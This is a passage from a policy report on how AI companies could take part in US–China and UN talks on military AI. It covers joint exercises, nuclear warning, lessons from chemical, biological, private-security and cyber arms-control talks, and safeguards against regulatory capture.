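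Company executives have attended events around these talks, but without an obvious technical role. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX joined the US delegation to Beijing in May, and that more than 20 chief executives attended the state dinner in September. The engineers who run the tests would be more useful for settling technical questions, such as how fast a developer can search its logs. Each government could consult its own companies before a session, so that neither side had to include the other's suppliers in the talks.

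### Joint exercises

The simplest exercise would rehearse the channel. Officials from two countries would receive a fictional alert, and a company's engineers would have to find the matching record in realistic but invented logs supplied by the company. The states would learn whether the right person answers, how long the search takes and what information the alert lacked. Because the model and port would be fictional, participants would give away few secrets, though each side would learn something about how fast the other responds.

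Exercises can also test the models. League and Dawson propose running one crisis a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying only whether the model has a set goal and whether it picks moves from a menu. That could help settle the argument over Payne's results. A company would have to keep the version unchanged during the study or let researchers run a copy on their own machines. Local copies would also keep classified scenarios off the company's servers, but the newest models may not be available in that form.

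Governments should be careful about what they conclude from such games. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames that use language models should not inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that this use is safe. Matlin would use the games to expose failures in models that influence decisions. On that view, reckless escalation in an exercise counts as a failure, but restraint does not prove that a model is safe.

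### Human control of nuclear decisions

The United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included such a commitment. Neither commitment covers the information given to the people making the decisions.

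That gap matters because a president could keep sole authority over a launch and still act on a false summary. People handled the report about the Chinese ship at every stage. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI could worsen people's blind spots in a crisis, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Deliberate deception adds to the danger. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, says hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

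Developers could tell states how their models handle contradictory warnings, how often the models invent sources and whether a short deadline makes their summaries more alarming. They could test for these problems with fictional data, without knowing anything about a real warning system. States could use the results to decide which tasks AI should not do at all. They might also require an analyst to check the original sensor data before any assessment of a possible nuclear attack written with AI goes to a leader, and to label the parts a model wrote.

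Secrecy is tighter here than anywhere else on the agenda. A company may not know whether its model feeds into nuclear warning. A government that described its safeguards in detail could show an enemy where to plant false data, as could anyone who published tests of how to confuse a model's warning summaries. States could still declare which functions they reserve for people, as they did for the launch decision, and leave the detailed results with each country's own testers. Even a declaration can be difficult to agree on, and no nuclear-armed state supported the General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command in the full vote. A bilateral statement about warning and intelligence may be easier to reach, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed on the launch decision and the false report about the ship gave both a recent reason to examine the steps before it.

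## What earlier talks learned from involving industry

Governments have involved private companies in arms-control and security talks before, with mixed results. Industry helped to secure a treaty on chemical weapons, but a few years later its objections counted against a similar agreement on biological weapons. The outcomes differed partly because of when governments consulted the companies and what they asked of them. Private security firms and technology companies have since been involved in talks too, and their markets look more like the one for military AI.

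### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted in 1992 and in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals used to make them also go into pesticides and other ordinary products, so a credible ban required inspectors to visit private factories.

Manufacturers had little reason to defend chemical weapons, but they worried that inspections would expose trade secrets and add costs. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) reports that the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which represented about 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing, announced its support for the convention in October 1987. The CMA asked the US government to protect confidential information and opposed any expansion of the planned factory checks.

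Two months earlier, the Soviet Union had agreed to short-notice inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. This ended a dispute that had held up the talks for years. Bernauer attributes the industry's late interest to the faster pace of the negotiations, which had suddenly brought a treaty within reach. Some AI companies may be waiting for a similar sign that binding rules are likely.

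Tucker (1998) reports in *Strengthening the BWC* that the US delegation had already invited the CMA to advise it in 1978, and that the arrangement lasted several years and built trust on both sides. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, ran workshops from 1974 and arranged visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States. Trapp (2012) recalls in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that negotiators and experts used these meetings to discuss issues "not yet ripe for negotiations". From 1987, trade associations also met the negotiators in Geneva.

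The best-known meeting was a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989. The United States and Australia first proposed to discuss the trade in chemicals and equipment that could help a country make weapons. Many developing countries suspected that the aim was export controls that would hold back their chemical industries, and there was a risk that some would boycott the event. The organisers therefore changed its purpose to supporting the treaty negotiations.

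Sixty-six states attended the talks, but Libya and Syria did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons, although the major producers had previously disagreed about inspections. American firms also announced a voluntary programme to report suspicious orders to the US government.

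Companies then helped test whether the draft rules would work. Governments and companies rehearsed inspections at working plants, and a paper from the Italian institute IAI describes these trials as a useful source of information for improving the text. The US industry also helped develop "managed access", under which inspectors and their hosts negotiate how much of a sensitive area the inspectors may see. A plant manager can switch off computers, lock away documents or cover equipment with a cloth. In return, the plant must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way, for instance by letting them take a sample from a pipe leading out of the covered equipment.

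This work helped in Washington, where two-thirds of the Senate had to approve the treaty. A White House working group estimated in a fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* (on the Federation of American Scientists website), that the treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies. About 1,800 of them would only have to tick a box about the range of chemicals they produced, and about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. The CMA estimated that if the United States stayed out, the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members could put $600 million of annual sales at risk.

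The White House wanted the treaty approved, so it had reason to play down the burden. Some business representatives opposed the treaty. The opening statement at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, warned of "destructive effects" on American business and of industrial espionage by foreign competitors. Tucker nevertheless considers the chemical industry's endorsement crucial to the Senate's approval.

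Since then the industry has both helped the treaty and lobbied over it. Companies let inspectors train at their plants. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) reported no major problems with protecting trade secrets and opposed more intensive routine inspections. It also argued that settling disputes over how inspectors take samples was not the highest priority. It complained that more than half of the member states had yet to pass the laws the treaty requires, and that the resulting mix of rules made more work for companies.

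Chemical plants, like AI models, can serve both civilian and military customers. But the companies at Canberra sold mainly to civilians and lost very little when states gave up chemical weapons. Anduril and Palantir sell mainly or largely to governments and could lose much of their income under a strict limit on military AI.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would add one. States would declare facilities capable of making such weapons, and inspectors could investigate suspected violations. The most controversial proposal would let inspectors visit declared sites even when nobody had alleged a violation.

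The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade body of American drug makers, supported the protocol's aim but wanted inspections only after an alleged violation. Its members feared losing trade secrets and having their reputations ruined by false accusations. Tucker mentions an estimate that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin are worth more than $1 billion. PhRMA also wanted three-quarters of the protocol's governing council to approve each inspection. On a council of 40, an inspection with 25 supporters would fail under this rule but pass under the simple majority that the US government came to favour.

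US officials involved drug makers much less than they had involved chemical makers. For three years the officials could not agree among themselves, because the defence, energy and commerce departments wanted lighter inspections than the National Security Council did. In September 1997 PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, urged the council's staff to settle on a position, but officials announced one in January 1998 without consulting the group. The industry was already wary because the State Department had badly handled a 1994 visit by Russian inspectors to a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement.

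The industry was late to offer a constructive proposal. In August 2000, experts from PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists published a joint paper on how the United States could apply the protocol. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues report in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* that both groups accepted declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access. They proposed that the site's manager, rather than the government, should decide what inspectors could see. They still disagreed about visits when no one had alleged a violation, which the scientists considered essential and the industry too risky.

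On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Mahley argued that the protocol would not help to verify compliance and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". At a press conference that day, he denied that lobbying by the drug industry had decided the matter (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

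That is at least partly believable. The Pentagon had long considered the ban essentially impossible to verify, and US agencies had secret biodefence research to protect. Ward (2004) attributes the protocol's failure to a flawed negotiating mandate that states had agreed to in 1994. The drug companies' objections probably reinforced a decision the government had other reasons to make. Better consultation might have removed those objections but would not necessarily have saved the protocol.

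After the talks failed, the Washington think tank CSIS asked more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug and biotechnology industry to plan trial inspections of the industry's plants. CSIS (2004) presents their report as proof that the industry could be as valuable a partner as the chemical makers had been. The US government had not run a comparable exercise with the industry during the talks.

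Biology is a closer parallel to AI than chemistry is. Chemical weapons matter militarily only in quantities of many tons, whereas a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria can make an effective weapon. The equipment for growing the bacteria is essentially the same as the equipment for making vaccines or even yogurt, so inspectors have to judge what a plant is for. A drug company's most valuable asset may also be information that fits in a computer file. The same is true of a frontier developer's model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

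Negotiators can also copy a precedent too closely. Dando and Whitby (2024) recall that one of the US concerns Mahley gave in 2010 was that many people had seen the chemical treaty as a model for the biological protocol. Diplomats who borrow from either case for military AI would have to allow for another difference, since drug makers were not selling armed forces what the treaty restricted.

### Private military and security companies

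Private military and security companies guard people, buildings and convoys in war zones, and some also support armed forces directly. In September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater, who were protecting US diplomats, killed 17 civilians in Baghdad. The scandal damaged the whole industry's reputation and gave firms that wanted to keep their government contracts a strong reason to show that they were more careful.

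Governments agreed on their own responsibilities first. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks behind the Montreux Document of September 2008, which 17 states endorsed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Iraq. The document restates states' existing legal duties and lists about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it, but it is not a treaty. Companies and civil society groups gave advice during the talks, but only states endorsed the result.

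Switzerland then helped the companies develop their own code of conduct, and 58 of them signed it in November 2010. The code limits the use of force and requires companies to vet and train their staff and to report incidents. By 2013 more than 700 companies had signed.

In the same year, governments, companies and civil society groups founded an association to oversee the code, with board seats split equally among the three. It certifies companies, monitors their work and handles complaints. About 135 companies joined at the start, fewer than a fifth of those that had signed the code, so many firms were evidently more willing to sign than to accept outside monitoring.

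The association can suspend or expel a member, but it cannot fine a company or close it down. Expulsion therefore hurts only a company whose customers care about membership. The US State Department, for example, made membership a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats, and Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code. Russia did not endorse the Montreux Document, and its Wagner Group fought in several African countries for governments that made no such demand.

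This market most resembles the one for military AI, because states both buy the service and write the rules. The voluntary framework that UNIDIR is preparing for AI suppliers will probably depend on buyers in the same way. But so far the Pentagon, the largest buyer, is using its contracts to remove the limits that suppliers set.

The association's methods may also work less well for AI developers. A security firm has to recruit and train more guards before it can take on more work, whereas a developer can supply another armed force by copying a file. People usually witness what guards do, but monitors who visited a developer's offices would learn little about how an armed force used its AI.

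### Cyber security

Technology companies had a direct interest in rules on cyberattacks because states were attacking their products and customers. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention". It would have obliged governments to spare civilian targets and report software flaws to the software's makers instead of hoarding them. Governments did not take up the idea of a treaty.

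Microsoft and other companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018 and promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. Later that year France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a list of nine non-binding principles that governments, companies and civil society groups can sign.

The UN talks were harder to enter. Non-governmental bodies could apply for accreditation to the open-ended working group on cyber security, which the General Assembly had set up for 2021 to 2025, but a single state could block any of them. Accredited organisations could speak during meetings alongside states and submit formal comments, while others could speak only afterwards, according to SC Magazine's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group*.

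In June 2022 the Tech Accord learned that a state had vetoed its application to take part in the talks. The group had more than 150 members by then, including Microsoft, Dell, Meta and Oracle. Access Partnership, a consultancy, counted more than 30 excluded organisations. The CyberPeace Institute, which was one of them, objected and pointed out that the rules asked states to use the veto "judiciously".

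The companies could have offered technical knowledge that many delegations lacked. According to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Industry Perspective Rejected*, its members could have explained which tools and methods attackers use and how the technology was likely to develop. They could still share some of this with delegates at informal consultations, two of which took place that July.

*Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) records that states still reached consensus on three annual reports and, in July 2025, on a final report. The working group set up a directory of contacts through which governments can reach each other and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. States remained divided over whether to write new norms and how international law applies in practice.

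It is hard to say how much the companies' exclusion mattered. Governments disagreed about law and politics, which engineers could not have settled, and a contact directory needs little technical advice. Companies' knowledge would have mattered much more for other topics, such as rules on reporting software flaws.

The successor body kept the veto. According to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026), states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in 2026. Russia objected to 43. An objecting state need not give a reason, and the applicant cannot appeal. The chair has up to three months to persuade objecting states to change their minds but cannot overrule them. The blocked organisations include security companies, universities and campaign groups, as well as Hakmeh's and Kaspar's own organisations.

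These organisations can still submit papers, hold side events and contribute to informal groups on particular themes. Hakmeh and Kaspar value those groups but argue that advice has less effect once a text has taken shape. They also point out that exclusion harms poorer states most, because these states often rely on meeting experts at the UN, while rich governments can ask their own companies for help.

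Of the four cases, the cyber talks deal with the technology most similar to military AI. Private companies run and update the systems and often detect an attack before any government does. UNIDIR has begun to study the parallel, and *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what talks on military AI could learn from the cyber talks about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. The contact directory looks easiest to borrow, because rival states facing an AI incident also need to know whom to call.

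The companies' position is less similar. In the cyber debate, they could mostly speak as makers and defenders of products that states were attacking. Suppliers of military AI also equip the attackers, as Anthropic did when its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, so delegates would have more reason to question the suppliers' motives.

### The conditions for useful involvement

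Five conditions seem to explain much of the difference between the cases.

| Condition | Chemical | Biological | Private security | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies wanted the rule | Yes, with secrets protected | Only in part | Yes, if they sought Western government contracts | Yes, for limits on states |
| A trade body spoke for most of them | Yes | Yes, for large US drug makers | Only in part | Only in part |
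| Both sides agreed how to protect secrets | Yes | No | Rarely an issue | Rarely an issue |
| Companies had a defined task | Write and test inspection rules | Not until late | Write a code and help run it | Not in the formal talks |
| Staying outside cost companies money | Yes, in lost trade | No | Yes, with some customers | No |

Shared interest between companies and governments is the condition that military AI meets least well. Chemical makers could support a total ban because they did not depend on the weapons for income. Many suppliers of military AI earn money from the systems under discussion, so few are likely to support a broad ban. Their interests are closer to those of governments on narrower subjects, such as preventing intrusions during tests, so governments can expect more help with testing and incidents than with limits on what companies may sell.

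The chemical industry also had associations that could represent nearly all its producers. Frontier AI developers are few enough to meet together, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. But the Forum deals with the safety of general models and does not represent drone makers or China's state-owned arms groups. Several associations would probably have to take part, and they might contradict one another. Even an organised industry group can be left out of talks, as the Tech Accord was.

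Managed access has a fairly good equivalent in AI. An outside tester can question a model and record its answers while the weights stay on the company's computers, much as an inspector can sample the output of a covered reactor. This protects the developer's secrets but not those of the armed force that uses the model. A chemical plant's manager usually knew which information was sensitive and could decide what to reveal, but a supplier of targeting software would need its customer's permission. In the biological talks, too, promises to companies could not remove the government's worries about its own secret research.

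It is harder to give AI companies a defined task than it was with chemical makers, who had to work out how inspectors could check a factory without learning its secrets. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, according to their danger and commercial uses, so companies could tell which rules covered them. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so it does not fit into such a list. Afina and Paoli (2025) similarly write that AI is far more than a "widget" with many applications.

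A useful task for companies would therefore address a particular use of military AI. They could draft the contents of a test report for software that proposes targets, or work out which records a developer needs to keep in case another country asks about an intrusion. ICCA complained in 2008 that the chemical treaty's definition of a plant site, which dated from the 1980s, no longer suited industrial parks shared by several companies. Work on military AI would need revising more often, because suppliers may change a product within weeks.

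The ease of copying a model also makes rules harder for outsiders to check. Inspectors can compare the materials a plant receives with what it produces. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria, which Tucker calls strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale weapons production. Copying a model uses up no materials that an inspector could find missing. Companies could help governments count chips and large data centres, which are physical and expensive, but an armed force needs far fewer chips to run a downloaded model than the developer needed to train it.

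Companies and countries that stay outside an agreement are also harder to penalise when models can be copied. Members of the chemical treaty could restrict trade with non-members because they controlled the supply of goods that non-members wanted. Similar restrictions might work for chips or cloud services, but not for a model that is already free to download. Conditions in defence contracts would affect more of the important suppliers, as they did for private security firms, but only if large buyers insisted on them.

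The governments that buy military AI are also the ones negotiating over it. In the chemical weapons talks, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to give up their own weapons, so a company that helped design strict inspections was helping its government get what it wanted. But many governments now want military AI quickly, so a company that reports a weakness may annoy its customer.

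Industry's technical help is therefore most valuable on subjects where the leading military powers already want an agreement. For military AI, these currently include incident notification and human control over nuclear launch, on which the United States and China have at least stated a common aim. Companies can still prepare technical proposals on other subjects, but these may go unused, like the trial inspections that drug industry experts planned after the biological weapons talks ended.

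## How a channel could be built and kept independent

The more governments rely on companies for technical help, the more easily companies can bend the rules towards their own interests. Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they should govern instead of the public. For military AI, SIPRI describes the danger as engagement with industry sliding into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. Organisers can design a channel to reduce this danger, although most safeguards slow the work down or put some companies off.

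### How capture works

Suppliers can capture a channel without bribing anyone or breaking a rule. Suppose diplomats want suppliers to retest targeting software after every significant update, and the suppliers would rather retest less often. The diplomats have no figures of their own, so they ask the suppliers how long a retest takes. The suppliers say six weeks, which is true of a full retest, but they don't mention that a partial one takes four days.

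One company then presents the problem as soldiers waiting for an update that could protect them, so the discussion focuses on delay rather than on the civilians whom an untested update might endanger. The same company is paying for the workshop, and the organiser, who hopes for more money next year, invites fewer critics. Afterwards the company offers a draft that counts an update as significant only if it changes the model's architecture, or basic structure. Many updates retrain the same model on new data, so suppliers could release them without any retest. The official who has to judge this wording is an engineer on loan from another supplier.

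Some of this help may be valuable, since the engineer on loan could be the only person in the ministry who understands the draft. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines capture as industry influence that brings about an outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, a company has not captured governments if it persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if they write a bad rule on their own. The definition is sensible but hard to apply to weapons, because people disagree about the public interest when a faster update might save soldiers but kill civilians.

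### What the evidence supports

SIPRI's essay by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, which draws on the institute's report *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*, is the most direct treatment of capture in talks on military AI. Blanchard and Bruun present capture as a risk that states can act to avoid. They argue that states need "informed authority", including the power to set the terms on which companies take part. They add that states have not yet agreed in any forum on what they want the talks to produce. Companies will probably find it easiest to influence the agenda in the next few years, because a well-prepared proposal will face few rivals.

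Research on civilian AI gives a better idea of the methods companies use to influence policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts such as congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of these methods and asked which mattered most in the United States.

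| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the armed forces on their own statistics. An AI ethics researcher said people ignore military and surveillance uses because they focus on text and image generation. Most interviewees nevertheless thought companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that large companies might use to keep out competitors.

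These interviews predate the Pentagon's $200 million awards to frontier developers and the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they warn that capture may look very different in international institutions.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same behaviour in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a research collection on regulation and capture, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms it described, from lobbying to research funding. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. The most common justification, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

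The total depends heavily on the readers' judgement. At first the two readers chose the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, overlapped in part on 44 and chose no mechanisms in common for 35. They then discussed each difference until they agreed or dropped the label. For example, one reader had treated a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing as economic pressure on the German government. The team limited that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article.

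The results also depend on which articles are counted, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues also define capture broadly enough to include ignoring existing laws, which many people would call lawbreaking rather than capture. They do not claim that the mechanisms changed any rule. Their count is good evidence that companies try many kinds of influence, but not of how often they succeed.

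### Why exclusion would not solve the problem

Companies could still lobby officials in private if governments kept them out of the talks to prevent capture. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described dinners and private meetings, and one noted that 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

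Private lobbying will continue whatever the organisers do, but a public channel would at least put a company's position on record. If a supplier told delegates that it could retest every update, and then told its own defence ministry that retesting was impossible, an official who knew both statements could ask why. A closed dialogue with no published papers would not provide this record and could easily become one more private meeting.

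Governments can also influence companies. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an opinion article, argues that states are starting to capture the firms whose technology they consider critical, and cites the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. That may be overstated, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and won one of its two lawsuits. But a supplier that depends on one ministry may well repeat the ministry's position and present it as technical advice. Organisers should therefore ask companies to declare their main government customers as well as their commercial interests, where secrecy rules allow.

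### Who convenes and who pays

A government can convene a dialogue quickly and then carry the results into the UN, but it may also be a customer of the companies it invites. A research institute is more independent of the buyers, but it still needs funding. All five major nuclear powers fund UNIDIR's new centre, which protects it from depending on any one of them. But all five also want military AI for their own forces, so they might all be reluctant to fund work on strict limits. Other research institutes face the same problem on a smaller scale. The Dutch defence ministry, itself a buyer of military AI, supported SIPRI's (2026) study of procurement, though nothing suggests that it influenced the findings.

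The simplest safeguard is for governments to pay for everything, including travel for delegates from poorer states. If they will not, companies could contribute to a common fund that does not let them choose the topics or speakers. The organiser would publish each contribution and cap it at, say, 10 per cent of the budget, so that the meetings could go on if one company left. An organiser that relied on one company for half its budget might drop an awkward topic before anyone complained about it. A 10 per cent cap would require at least ten contributors, and finding them could delay the start.

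### Which companies to admit

If organisers simply open registration, the companies with policy staff in Geneva will fill most of the places. SIPRI (2025) consulted small and medium-sized AI firms and found that many felt far less equipped than the major companies to deal with military and other harmful uses of their products. These uses were rarely a priority for them. Such firms will need travel support and short questions to answer. A trade association could speak for them, but two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions.

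Organisers could instead reserve places for each type of supplier (arms makers, defence-technology companies, cloud and chip providers, and model developers) and rotate these places every year. This would also stop a handful of American companies from dominating the discussion. PAX and Privacy International warn that a few firms with unusually close ties to government already hold a dangerous amount of power. But a company with highly relevant knowledge might have to wait its turn, so organisers would need some freedom to call extra witnesses.

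Chinese companies should have places too, since a test standard that only American and European suppliers had discussed would look partisan to many states. A private developer such as DeepSeek might be able to say more than a state-owned arms maker about what happens after armies download a model. Secrecy and export rules would prevent Chinese and American engineers from discussing much of their work, so mixed sessions would have to keep to published information. That still leaves plenty to discuss, such as how to report test results.

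Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, need their own places in the channel because a rule can affect them very differently from other developers. Suppose a draft requires developers to monitor every military use of their models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could do some of this, but an open-weight developer could not and might have to leave the market. If only server-based developers advised on the draft, they could drive out a competitor, perhaps without meaning to.

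Open-weight developers also have interests to defend. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Organisers should hear from both open-weight and closed developers on any rule that treats them differently.

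### Whether companies advise or draft

If companies only give advice, governments may adopt a rule that engineers cannot apply, but companies that draft the rule can choose definitions and exceptions that few diplomats will notice. Birhane and colleagues report that successive versions of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft, weakened the protections for human rights until these became optional. Other pressures may have contributed, since European leaders were also calling for lighter regulation.

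A reasonable division of work is for companies to propose how to measure a risk and for states to decide how much of it to accept. Engineers can explain how to count the civilian lorries that software mistakes for rocket launchers. They have no special authority to say how many such mistakes are tolerable, because that decision requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage and cost. The two tasks are not always separate, since the choice of test images can make the same software look safe or dangerous. Government experts should therefore write the text themselves and ask independent testers to check any measure that a company proposes.

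One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the period before a first draft exists may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. Campaigners and small states that receive a finished text can usually change only its details, so they should see the companies' proposals at the same time as the drafters do.

Birhane and colleagues also mention research on the tobacco industry that calls for binding rules on all contact between officials and companies. Tobacco is an imperfect model because defence ministries, unlike health ministries regulating cigarettes, want to buy the product and need suppliers to explain it. They could still adopt part of the tobacco approach, such as publishing records of meetings and requiring a waiting period before an official who worked on the rules may join a supplier. A long waiting period would make it harder for governments to recruit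 engineers, so a year might be a sensible start.

### What stays confidential

Companies will not discuss failures if a competitor or an enemy can read the transcript. But control over information came up as a channel of influence in nine of the 17 interviews, and secrecy makes that control easier. Organisers could keep the discussion private while publishing the names of participants and funders, the participants' interests and every written proposal, although some companies would then stay away.

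A company may say that secret test results support its proposal. Delegates should not have to rely on results they cannot see, so an independent evaluator with the right clearance could examine them and report whether they support the claim. If the company or its customer refuses this review, the drafters should treat the claim as an opinion. They may lose some accurate information, but otherwise any company could win an argument by citing evidence that nobody could check.

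Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure rules alone could curb industry influence. A published list of meetings helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to read it and object.

### Civil society and states without an AI industry

A delegate from a small state may have nobody at home who can assess a company's paper. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports that industry developed nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, so much of the experience of building them is within companies. Without independent help, the delegate must choose between trusting the company and distrusting everything it says.

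Independent researchers could provide some of that help. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* argues that AI researchers should take part at every stage of regulation. But many rely on companies for funding or computing power, so they are less independent than they may look. One interviewee asked a small group of conference participants, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever had ties to Google DeepMind, and a large share had. Advisers should declare such ties, but excluding everyone who has them would leave too few people.

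A permanent body could also collect information for all states. A SIPRI report that draws lessons from the EU's AI Act recommends investing in an oversight body of this kind. For military AI, it could begin as a small team that summarises companies' papers in plain language and notes which claims someone outside the company has checked. States would have to fund it for years before they could judge its value.

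Regional meetings make it easier for more governments to contribute. Afina describes five consultations in 2025 whose partners included Kenya and Pakistan. Similar meetings before each Geneva session would let governments discuss their views with each other before companies make their case, though the extra meetings might add several months.

Campaign groups should have the right to publish a reply alongside any company's paper. Some states may resist this. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), a law article, observes that former colonies have consistently guarded their sovereignty. These countries may be wary of foreign campaigners as well as foreign companies. The article also finds that states often reassert their authority after private actors have gained a larger role, which suggests that capture is reversible.

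### Reaching a forum that can act

A proposal has no effect until a government or a UN body takes it up. Proposals on military AI in general would most naturally go to the Geneva dialogues of 2027 and 2028, while those on autonomous weapons would have to go to the CCW expert group. Only states can turn a proposal into an agreed text in either forum, so a company needs at least one government to sponsor its idea. That government should say publicly where the idea came from.

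The UN's new cyber mechanism offers a way to connect the two groups. Its first substantive meeting lasted five days, in New York in July 2026. On the third day, delegates held an interactive dialogue with outside organisations, between their own discussions of international law and of confidence-building measures, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A fixed session lets every accredited organisation be heard and leaves the rest of the week to states. For military AI, the session would be better held on the first day, before delegates settle their positions, and without the veto that has kept many organisations out of the cyber talks.

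The United States and Russia opposed the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI, so they may ignore whatever the Geneva dialogues produce. States that want results sooner could write an agreed test method into their own contracts, which would affect their suppliers, including American ones.

### Three forms compared

The table compares three ways to organise a channel. The entries describe how each would probably work, since none is yet a permanent part of the talks on military AI.

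| | Standing advisory group to the UN talks | Closed informal dialogue run by an institute | Company-only body that reports to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | States | The institute | The companies |
| Who else takes part | Researchers and civil society | Officials, lawyers and researchers | Nobody, unless invited |
| Likely funding | States | Governments, foundations or companies | Members' fees |
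| Public record | Papers, members and their interests | A short summary | Whatever the members release |
| Route to states | Direct | Through officials who attend | A report that states can adopt or ignore |
| Main risk | The same few experts advise for years | Outsiders cannot trace the influence | Companies settle the text before states see it |
| Best use | Reviewing proposals | Learning what companies are able to disclose | Agreeing technical formats |

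The closed dialogue seems the best way to attract companies that avoid the UN. A SIPRI expert workshop on bias in military AI included Palantir, OpenAI, the International Committee of the Red Cross and governments. Neither Palantir nor OpenAI appears in the UN documents on the earlier talks. One workshop on a narrow legal subject is not enough to show that either company would join a longer process, but it suggests the format matters to them.

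A standing advisory group would be more open and have a clearer route to decisions. States would first have to agree on its members, and if they decided by consensus, one government could block a company or a campaign group. The NYU Center also warns that designing new institutions before agreeing on their purpose could reproduce the weaknesses of existing ones. States could limit that risk by giving the group a mandate that ends with the last dialogue in 2028.

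A company-only body would be the quickest to set up and the easiest to capture, since nobody outside industry would see the early drafts. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments often defer to it. Such a body could usefully settle the format of log files, but it should not decide what counts as a significant update, and it should report any disagreement among its members.

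The most practical course is probably to start in 2027 with a closed dialogue run by an institute, and to require companies to publish any proposal they want governments to consider. States could add an advisory group later if there were enough proposals to justify one.

### A company's paper at the 2027 Geneva dialogue

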